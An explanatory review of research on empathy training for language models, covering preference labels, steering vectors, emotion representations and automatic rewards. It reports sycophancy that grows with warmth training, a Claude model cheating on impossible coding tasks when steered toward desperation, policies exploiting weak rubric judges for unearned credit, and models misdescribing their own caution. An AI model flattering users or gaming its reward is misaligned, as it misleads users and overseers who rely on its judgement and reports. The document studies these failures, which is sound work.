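The lay raters found the replies about equally helpful despite the differences in content. On a scale from 0 to 4, the default replies averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. If preference labels followed these ratings, a reward model would learn little preference for either persona. Critics of preference training describe a different pattern, in which raters reward agreement. If raters overlook endorsement, training on their labels would leave the amount of endorsement roughly as it was in the base model. The data are still compatible with a small preference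 for the friend, which strong optimisation could enlarge.

### A month with a warmer model

Labels also record a reaction at one moment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined the effects of talking to a warm model every weekday for four weeks.

They needed to vary the model's manner by precise amounts and keep it fixed, even if a participant asked it to behave differently. They used a steering vector. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in each of its layers. A steering vector v is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer without changing the model itself:

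steered activations = original activations + λ × v

The number λ sets how strongly the model, Llama-3.1-70B, seeks a relationship with the user. At 0 the model behaves as usual. Negative values make it formal and distant. Positive values make it use humour, display emotion, claim personal experience and show interest in the user. A reply can acknowledge someone's feelings without doing any of these things, so λ is not a measure of empathic communication.

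The team trained v with an extension of direct preference optimisation, using about 16,000 pairs of replies. Each pair had one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. The aim was that adding v would make the relationship-seeking reply more probable and the other less probable, and that subtracting v would do the reverse. Language models wrote the pairs to a specification, so the data did not record anyone's preferences, although it had the format of preference data.

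The vector's effect persisted when simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through. The model's score for relationship-seeking moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had received their manner from a prompt. Results on most tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little over the range used in the trials (λ = −1 to 1). Sycophancy, however, rose steadily with the dose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. The combination of largely intact knowledge and increased agreement supports Ibrahim and colleagues' findings with a different method.

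In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for conversations of five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five doses, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session (0–100) | +11 |
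| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

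The relationship-seeking models' advantage in engagement shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the distant models rose by 0.19. The advantage was nearly three times as large on the first day as at the end. Preference labels usually come from raters who compare two replies once, much like participants on the first day, so the labels would overstate how much people continue to like this kind of warmth.

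Attachment changed in the opposite direction. Participants felt sadder at the end of the week's conversations as the month went on, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking models, even though people felt less understood over time. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimated that relationship-seeking models caused one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of distant ones. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, the estimate was one extra case for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a distant model.

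It is less clear whether this attachment is harmful. The main measure was agreement with one statement about feeling sad that the conversations were over, and much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People may feel the same sadness when an evening class they enjoyed ends.

The team combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into the two health scores. The 95% interval for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a month of extra warmth made almost no difference on average in this population. Mood improved slightly right after conversations with the warmer models, but that benefit also shrank.

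Those results compare one kind of AI with another, and the trial had no randomised group without AI. The nearest substitute is a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the model once and answered the questionnaires a month later. People who had discussed their feelings every weekday ended with about the same emotional health as that group. A general sample may also hide effects on the people for whom empathy matters most, such as those who have just lost a job and told nobody.

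### Choosing a person anyway

People seem to want more from comfort than highly rated replies give them. In the studies by Wenger and colleagues described earlier, participants chose whether each reply would come from a human or an AI. They chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in the first three studies. In the fourth, which used situations from their own lives, they chose the human 58% of the time, even though they rated the AI's replies 0.26 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale.

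The preference was modest, and it varied. In the fourth study, about a quarter of participants chose AI for most of their situations. The human option was a stranger, so the studies provide little evidence about how people choose between a chatbot and a friend.

One possible explanation is that people value empathy because it takes effort. Participants gave higher empathy ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, and the link was stronger for human replies in two of the three studies that tested it. But they also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says it is unclear whether people really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were a person. A general reluctance to rely on algorithms could also explain the choices.

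This preference for people should not distort preference labels, since both replies in a pair come from the same model. But it limits what a high score means, because users may still prefer to hear from a person even if a model can write better condolences than most people. Wenger suggests in the interview that AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available. The user who lost a job may have a family to talk to, so a reply that helps them break the news might do more good than one that scores higher for warmth.

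### Keeping the warmth and losing the costs

The therapist persona is the best evidence that a model can comfort people without endorsing whatever they say. It soothed more than the default and endorsed slightly less. Shi and colleagues' matched-tone training similarly suggests that a model can be warm without becoming less honest. Both results depended on a developer deciding in advance what a good reply should do. Lay raters did not score the therapist persona higher for endorsing less, so a developer relying only on their labels would not have selected it.

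Attempts to reduce sycophancy can also easily overcorrect. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy, but seven of the eight models then failed significantly more often to validate feelings appropriately. Even an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth had this effect on two of the four models that received it. Adding an accuracy reward to an empathy reward might have the same effect if designers did not also measure how well the model comforted people.

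Because people dislike too much warmth, training on their ratings would keep a model from becoming warm enough to put them off, but it would not prevent harms they do not notice. In Kirk's trial, participants liked moderate relationship-seeking best, at about λ = 0.5, and liked the strongest level less, but attachment peaked at the same moderate level. Kirk's team scored 100 models on the same scale and placed the typical 2025 release at about λ = 0.28. Training such a model on first impressions would therefore tend to make it more relationship-seeking, up to roughly the level at which people become most attached.

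These findings should not be treated as evidence of a single harm. Telling a user that all severance terms are the same is clearly a mistake. Agreeing that a manager was unfair may be a mistake, but Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes right. Feeling sad when a conversation ends may be a warning sign or an ordinary feeling. Each study also changed something different: a general writing style, a role in a prompt or a display of friendship. None followed people who acted on a warm model's wrong answer or measured whether endorsement left anyone worse off.

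### A trial that could settle the matter

A decisive trial would start with one model and one set of paired replies to people in trouble. Lay raters would choose the reply in each pair that shows more understanding of the person's feelings. Experts would answer the same question about the same pairs, with instructions to mark down false statements and unsupported endorsement. A third set of labels would cover something unrelated to warmth, such as which reply is better organised. The team would train one version of the model on each set of labels and move all three equally far from the original. The third version would show how much damage comes from training alone, which Ibrahim's and Shi's teams disagree about.

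The researchers would recruit people with a real problem, such as a recent job loss, and randomly assign them to one of the three versions or to a group without a chatbot for at least three months. Participants would rate the replies throughout. Specialists who did not know which version had produced a reply would check samples for errors and endorsement. The researchers would also record what people did, including whether they read the severance terms before signing and whom else they talked to, and would measure well-being again some weeks after access ended.

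A trial would need about 1,570 people per group, or 6,300 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference in well-being of 0.1 standard deviations. That is about three times the size of Kirk's main trial, though adjusting for people's well-being at the start would reduce the number needed.

If the version trained on lay labels received the highest ratings but made more errors than the third version, or left people worse off, the labels would be at fault, not just warmth. If the expert-labelled version earned similar ratings without the added errors or harm, developers would have a reason to pay for experts. The lay-preference view would gain the most support if the three chatbots differed only in their ratings. Because one of the versions might give distressed people bad advice, the team would have to decide in advance what error rate would lead it to withdraw that version.

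## What a model trained this way has learned

Suppose the trained model answers the job-loss message with "No wonder you keep going back over it." Three things could explain this reply. The model may have learned a style of wording, in which any mention of trouble leads to sympathetic phrases. It may have learned a strategy for pleasing raters, producing whatever they tend to approve of, whether or not anything like intention is involved. Or it may have a working representation of the user's feelings, an internal state that changes with what the user probably feels and helps determine the reply.

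Changing the user's message can help distinguish these readings. If the user adds, "I'd been hoping for this, because the payoff clears my mortgage", a model that has learned only a style of wording will still offer condolences, while one that represents the user's feelings should stop. If the user instead adds, "Severance terms are all the same anyway", a model that has learned to please will tend to agree. A model could both represent users' feelings and try to please them, since knowing how people feel makes it easier to flatter them. Replies alone may not show what a model has learned, so researchers have also studied the labels, the reward model, the policy's internals and models' descriptions of themselves.

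### What the labels reward

A label doesn't record why the rater preferred a reply, but patterns across thousands of labels can suggest a reason. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find such patterns without choosing in advance which features to look for. They convert each reply in a pair into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then expresses the difference as a combination of about four features from a fixed set of 32. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature, for example as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

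The team analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with right answers. None was about empathy, but several of the features are relevant to the choice between replies A and B.

| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in its chance of being preferred (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over advice about mindset | +17 |
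| Community Alignment | Puts things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |

Reply A ends with a question and gives no advice, so the first two rows count against it and the Reddit row counts in its favour. Developers often mix datasets, and a model trained on these together would get conflicting training signals about how to answer someone in trouble.

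A model can also learn only about differences between the replies in its dataset. If both replies in a pair begin "I'm so sorry", the label doesn't show whether people like that opening. Movva and colleagues found that replies in PRISM, which came from 21 models, differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Replies in Community Alignment, where one model wrote four replies with deliberately diverse values, differed more in content. A developer who wants labels to reward understanding therefore needs pairs in which one reply shows more understanding than the other.

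The descriptions capture much, but not all, of what the labels reward. The features predicted raters' choices with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a full reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some annotators had written down their reasons, which matched at least one active feature in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

A feature can also predict choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen. Most annotators were politically in the centre or on the left, and the examples suggest they marked these replies down because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant. Similarly, raters might reward "No wonder you keep going back over it" because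 it fits the message, and the reward model might learn to reward the phrase "No wonder" whether or not it fits.

The strongest evidence for the method is that its description of what the labels taught was accurate enough for the team to change it. They took up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels where the refusal feature was strongest and reversed them to favour refusing toxic requests. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 9% to 46%, with no loss on other tests.

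*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of traits and uses a language model to mark which of two replies shows each trait more. It measures how strongly annotators favor a trait by multiplying kappa by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the replies. In the MultiPref dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo favored similar traits to different degrees. Verbosity scored about 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and language models may follow simpler rules than experts do. If that also holds for comforting messages, a model trained on the cheaper labels would learn more about style and less about whatever else experts notice.

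### Tracing a score to named features

The same kind of autoencoder can go inside a reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM. They take the internal activity halfway through a Llama model at the last token of a text (a token is a word or part of a word), and train an autoencoder to rebuild it from a few features. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the menu has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then discard the later layers and train the rest on ordinary preference labels, with the reward as a weighted sum:

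reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Here z is how active a feature is and w is the weight that training gives it. An invented example shows why this would be useful for empathy:

| Feature | Weight | Activity in reply A | Activity in reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the loss | 0.30 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Assures the user of blamelessness | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

Reply A scores 1.10 and reply B scores 0.25, a gap of 0.85, so the model predicts that A will get 70% of votes. The developer can now see that 0.50 of that gap comes from "You did nothing wrong". Setting that weight to zero would reduce the gap to 0.35 and the predicted share for A to 59%.

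All this depends on whether the features are named accurately. GPT-4o named each feature after reading texts that activated it. One feature covers calculations, programming and stories with a technical theme, and another covers privacy, respect and responsible communication. A name that broad would be a problem here, because a feature called "supportive language" might respond to acknowledgement, endorsement or both. Preference training also changes the layers that feed the autoencoder. The team names the features after this training, so the names are current, but a feature that once had a single meaning may now have several.

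Zhang and colleagues tested some features by changing their weights. Altering a set related to safety shifted scores substantially on the data they targeted and very little elsewhere, which is good evidence that the names roughly describe what those features do. A stricter test is to predict from a feature's name alone which new replies will activate it. Movva and colleagues did this for their own features and kept only those that passed.

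*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead picks the 128 features that are active more often in preferred replies than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. SparseRM measures how far a reply's activity points in each of these 256 directions, and a small neural network turns the measurements into a score. With about 1,000 labelled examples, SparseRM was more accurate than every rival on a truthfulness test and most rivals on two safety tests, while training less than 1% as many parameters. This shows that the directions carry information about people's preferences, but not what each direction means. The score is also harder to break down than SARM's, because the final network can combine directions in ways that a simple sum cannot.

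Neither team tested empathy. Even a reward model trained on perfect labels would show only what training rewarded, not what the policy learned, because a policy can earn the same reward in more than one way. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* therefore uses probes to estimate the feedback signal inside the trained model and compares that estimate with the real feedback.

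### Emotions inside the policy

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To compute a vector for each emotion, the team averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. Researchers can measure how active an emotion vector is, or add it to the model's internal activity during generation, as Kirk and colleagues did with a vector for relationship-seeking.

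These vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a cheerful user says they have taken Tylenol, feel great and want help getting more. When only the dose changed, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became much more active. The user was still cheerful, so the vector reflects the danger of the situation rather than the user's feelings.

Dialogues in which the team gave each speaker a random emotion provide better evidence of how Claude represents the user's feelings. Claude represented the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other speaker's emotion along another. It can therefore keep information about the user's emotion separate from the tone of its own words as it writes a reply. The same two sets appeared in conversations between any two characters, which suggests that Claude learned to do this by predicting stories and dialogue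 rather than from training on users.

Other results look more like a habitual tone. The team wrote eight messages, including one from a user fired without warning after fifteen years, one about a boring report and one about 3,000-year-old honey. For all eight, the "loving" vector became more active between the end of the message and the start of the reply, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

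The team also added and subtracted vectors to see how Claude's replies changed. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and had become afraid to paint. Claude normally expressed polite doubt. It called the paintings a gift when the team added the "loving" vector, and rejected the belief more bluntly when they subtracted it. Across the test, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made replies more sycophantic, while subtracting them made replies less so but harsher. So in this model, warmth and agreement partly share an internal cause, which would help explain why training for one can increase the other.

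The vectors can also affect behaviour without changing the wording in a noticeable way. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added. In one example, the added desperation led Claude to cheat, but the text showed no visible emotion. A rater who reads only the reply would miss this influence.

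Much of this was present before Claude became an assistant. The team compared the finished model with its base model and found similar patterns of active emotions, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral messages and 0.67 on difficult ones. When an isolated user wrote that only the AI really listened, the "empathetic" and "loving" vectors were highly active in both models. Later training generally made "brooding" and "reflective" more active and "playful" and "exuberant" less active. The finished model also expressed its concern about the user's isolation more directly. Claude's later training involved more than preference labels, so the comparison can't isolate their effect, but it suggests that training mostly changed when the model uses representations it already had. Consistent with this, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion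 vectors had the expected effect in all nine small models tested, including base models.

### Detecting empathy and controlling it

An emotion vector still does not measure empathic communication. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, built vectors for the three components of EPITOME by contrasting 100 replies that showed each component with 100 that did not. They added the vectors to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama, the explorations vector raised the explorations score by 0.57 on the two-point scale but lowered the emotional reactions score by 0.23. In all three models, the interpretations vector pointed partly away from the other two. No single setting therefore controls empathy as a whole, and a developer who makes a model ask more questions may also make it show less sympathy or understanding.

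The three vectors also account for little of the change inside the model when a prompt alters its manner. Telling a model to play different kinds of people changed its empathy scores considerably, but only about 3% of the change in its internal activity (measured by squared size) lay along these vectors.

These experiments rely on automatic scores, which can change with wording. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) therefore separates three questions: whether a program can detect empathy in a model's internal activity, whether adding a vector to that activity changes an automatic score, and whether people notice a difference. Jisun detected directions for emotional resonance and for recognising the other person's experience in three models, even after correcting for surface wording. Adding the resonance direction raised the score for emotional reactions by 0.29 points out of 2 in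 Qwen, about a quarter of the natural difference between replies to emotional and neutral messages. The gain was 8% of that difference in Llama and 4% in Gemma. Jisun acknowledges that the classifier can't show whether the steered replies contain more empathy or just more emotional language.

Adding the recognition direction had no measurable effect, but the classifier may have missed one. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of equally warm replies in which one reply showed a more specific understanding of the person, and the classifier could not reliably identify that reply. In a separate check on warmth, six volunteers also did barely better than guessing, choosing the intended reply in 23 of 42 judgements. The difference between sounding warm and understanding someone separates the first reading from the third, but these tools are not precise enough to measure it.

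Pleasing people may not be a single thing inside a model either. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) derived one vector from agreement with false facts and another from agreement with opinions. In a Gemma model, the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical), and each controlled both kinds of agreement about equally well. In a Llama model, each vector worked much less well on the other kind. Training a model not to agree with the false claim that all severance terms are the same might therefore leave it just as ready to agree with the opinion that the manager was unfair.

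### Asking the model

Asking a model how it behaves would be much easier than observing its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether the answers are useful. Earlier studies had given models personality questionnaires designed for people, which might have explained a poor match between answers and behaviour. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers.

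The answers were consistent and fell into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary replies from the same models. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows the correlations between the measures across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description and people's ratings | Self-description and language models' ratings | People's and language models' ratings |
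|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, is cautious) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The models' self-descriptions failed most clearly on guardedness. People and language models largely agreed on which models were cautious, but the models' own descriptions didn't predict this. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-descriptions did somewhat better on verbosity, though with only 25 models the correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance.

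Of the five traits, responsiveness is the closest to empathy. On that trait, the models' self-descriptions matched other language models' ratings much better than they matched people's, so they would have seemed fairly accurate if checked only against a language model. The evidence for this difference is one statistical test that was only just significant, but the link between self-descriptions and language models' ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting.

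The questionnaire may also lead models to answer in a way that they don't in conversation. The models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same behaviours. Either way, a model's statement that it cares how the user feels is poor evidence of how it will answer the user, and even weaker evidence of what goes on inside it.

### The dispute over simulated empathy

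In the Harvard Gazette's *‘If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring.’*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz calls it a mistake even to describe a chatbot as empathic. In Véliz's view, it offers "a kind of simulation of empathy", because nobody on the other side of the screen cares. Véliz also argues that chatbots do not track the truth and will say whatever people prefer, and that their apparent empathy misleads users into thinking the chatbot understands them and has their interests at heart.

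Wenger and colleagues describe a contrary, recipient-focused view, which judges empathy by what it does for the person who receives it. At the same event, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain shared some of Véliz's worries but urged people to recognise how much chatbots' abilities have improved. He asked whether anyone would turn down a chatbot that helped them keep to their long-term goals.

The two sides partly disagree about a word. For labellers, empathy is a property of the text, so a model can show it without feeling anything. Véliz means something that requires a person who cares. But Véliz's objection also contains a factual claim, that nobody is there, and preference labels cannot test it. Imagine two models that write exactly the same replies, one of which has feelings while the other has none. Raters who don't know which is which will label them identically:

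P(label | these replies, feelings) = P(label | these replies, no feelings)

Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a claim is true doesn't help decide it. Training rewards caring language whether or not the model feels anything, which makes the model's behaviour even less informative about whether it does. Labels also can't show that a user doesn't feel understood, since a user may feel understood by a model that feels nothing.

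### What would decide

To choose between the three readings, researchers could vary the user's feelings and beliefs independently. The person who lost a job could be distressed or relieved, and could believe that all severance terms are the same or know that they differ, which gives four messages. If the model offered condolences in all four, that would suggest it had learned a style of wording. If it agreed whenever the user held the false belief, that would suggest it had learned a strategy for pleasing people. If it offered condolences only when the user was distressed, that would suggest it takes account of feelings, but it might still be reacting to a few words in the message.

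The next step would be to change the model's internal activity without changing the message. While the model answers the distressed user, researchers could replace its representation of the user's emotion with the one it forms for the relieved user. If the reply switches from comfort to congratulation but otherwise stays sensible, the model was using that representation. If only a few emotional words change, the representation has more to do with style. Running the test before and after preference training would show what the labels added to the base model. People who have been in the user's situation would need to judge the replies, since the automatic classifier could not recognise specific understanding.

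The same test would bear on Véliz's claim that chatbots say whatever people prefer, because a model that comforts the distressed user and still corrects the false belief is not just saying what the user prefers. Whether the model feels anything is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would need to agree on which internal processes amount to feeling something, and then look for them in the model. The emotion vectors in Claude would not be enough evidence, because they also become active when Claude reads about a fictional character's feelings.

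## Whether automatic rewards can do without human validation

A developer can now train a model for empathy without anyone reading its replies. A simulated user supplies the reward, a language model grades the results, and a benchmark measures any improvement. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested whether such training can change a model in ways these automatic checks don't detect.

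They used RLVER, where the reward is a simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation, and varied the share of simulated users who privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ten runs, with shares of 0%, 12%, 24.6% (RLVER's own share) and 50%.

The model isn't told what each user wants, so it could please the validation-seekers in two ways. It could infer who they are and endorse only them, which the team calls targeting, or it could endorse everyone more readily, which the team calls a threshold shift.

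### A lower bar for everyone

The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in half of them. A reply counted as endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled the replies without being shown which model had written them.

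The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, according to Qwen3.6's labels. Training without validation-seekers left this rate at 34–36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix raised the rate by 3.1 points according to Qwen3.6's labels and 4.4 points according to Gemma-4's. At those rates, RLVER's own mix would add about 8 to 11 points.

Asking for honesty did not measurably limit the rise in endorsement. When at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, endorsement rose by 11 points, compared with 13 when they didn't ask, a difference small enough to be chance. Even in the original model, the request lowered endorsement by less than 4 points.

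A model might endorse more people because it can no longer tell who is at fault, or because it needs less evidence before it takes the poster's side. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Suppose each post gives the model some amount of evidence that the poster is blameless, and the model endorses the poster if the evidence clears a bar. The evidence varies from post to post along a normal curve, with a higher average for posters who really are blameless. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the height of the bar, measured from the midpoint between those averages. Both can be worked out from two endorsement rates:

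d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of blameless posters that the model endorses, and F is the share of at-fault posters that it endorses. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

The first row of the table uses the original model's rates. The second applies the average changes that Zhang and colleagues report for a 50% share of validation-seekers. The third shows a hypothetical model that cannot distinguish the two groups.

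| Model | Blameless posters endorsed | At-fault posters endorsed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Trained with 50% validation-seekers | 79% | 50% | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| Unable to tell them apart | 65% | 65% | 0 | −0.39 |

The trained model's bar is much lower, but it separates the two groups at least as well as before. The bar fell further, by 0.69, when measured with Gemma-4's labels, and d′ again did not fall. So the model did not need to learn more about who is at fault. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the mix of users instead, for example by adding some who reward being challenged. They also tried penalising endorsement in the reward, but the results varied between runs, and they do not recommend it.

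### Why the user mix was the cause

Drift from the original model doesn't seem to explain the change. Models trained with more validation-seekers did drift further, but the scores of models trained without them never changed by more than 3 points in either direction, however far those models drifted.

The team also replaced the emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The model's instructions did not say what the user wanted or mention agreement. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap between the 50% and 0% mixes was still 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score. The conversation included the users' replies, so the ratings probably still reflected their hidden preference. A developer who replaces a suspect reward with a neutral-sounding one may therefore get much the same result.

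The policy could do little to tailor its responses to what each user wanted, because a user's opening message predicted this with only 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. During training, endorsement also rose from 71% to 92% among users who wanted to reflect on or analyse what had happened. This fits the theory that training averages over unobserved preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out for preference labels.

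When the team told the policy each user's goal during training, it did learn to tailor its endorsements to that goal. It then endorsed at least 96% of people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than the original model had. Its endorsements still did not correspond any better to who was at fault. Asking users what they want has the same limit. A user who has lost a job can say they want reassurance, but this does not show whether they deserve it.

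### What the benchmarks missed

Zhang and colleagues' trained models endorsed at-fault posters 6 to 25 points more often than the original did, but three standard tests did not reveal this. *ELEPHANT*'s validation score did not rise, because it measures warmth and counts most warm replies as validating even if they also name the poster's fault. On a test of factual sycophancy, the Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original. Scores on EQ-Bench 3 ranged from 48 to 58 and were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers.

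Models that other teams have released show a similar pattern. By both judges' labels, five of the six usable ones were more likely than their base models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. Kardia-R1's rate rose from 30% to 64%. But the team had predicted that RLVER's GRPO version and MINT-4B would both show the effect, and only the first did, with a rise of 3 to 6 points. MINT-4B's rate did not rise by Qwen3.6's labels and barely rose by Gemma-4's. These comparisons are also weaker evidence than the experiment, since each released model differs from its base in data, reward and training method.

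The experiment has limits too. Nearly all of it used one small model and one simulator, and it tested single replies to English posts after training in Chinese. The verdicts come from Reddit readers who had heard only one side of each conflict. Even so, unlike the benchmarks, those verdicts provided a human judgement of the user's conduct that was independent of how the reply sounded.

Two university students who did not know the hypothesis also checked the judges by labelling 150 replies from original and trained models. The students' kappa with each other was 0.82. On the 132 replies where the students agreed, the two judges gave the same label as them 97% and 96% of the time. Those 132 replies leave out the hardest cases, but the judges' kappas with one student's labels for all 150 were still 0.82 and 0.79. This is good evidence that the endorsement labels measure what they are meant to.

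### When a policy learns to fool its judge

In RLVER, the reward worked as its designers had specified, and the problem was whom the simulated users represented. Rewards from a written rubric can also fail because the judge gives a reply credit it has not earned. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It used medical and science questions, so its results apply to empathy only by analogy.

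They trained the same small Qwen model twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini marking the rubric and once with GPT-OSS-120B. On medical replies written before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and the stronger one on 92%. The panel took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the team looked at which criteria the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

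exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. This estimate is conservative because a rejection doesn't count if even one panel model accepts the criterion.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the credit the policy was learning to get was unearned. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies trained with the weak judge in medicine showed the same rise.

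The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. It accepted a reply that met only part of a multi-part criterion, credited a claim that the reply only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that did not meet the criterion. An empathy rubric would allow similar mistakes. If a criterion reads "acknowledges the loss and invites the user to say more", a careless judge might give full marks for "I'm so sorry".

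The weak judge's scores kept rising to the end of training, so they gave no sign of a problem. On the separate HealthBench test, however, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write replies, and measured how probable those replies would be for the same policy without the rubric. In training with the weak judge, this probability stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but it cannot show whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones.

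Fixed checks can make a reward system somewhat harder to trick. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about images, used a program to check any criterion with a definite answer and left only the rest to a judge. Of the replies designed to trick the system, 18.0% received undeserved credit, compared with 21.2% without the program. An empathy rubric has few criteria that a program could check this way.

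### When the rubric leaves things out

Accurate marking did not guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the medical policy trained under the strong judge with its base model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78% without it.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. The trained policy learned to include more. On seven-point scales, its answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for accuracy, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

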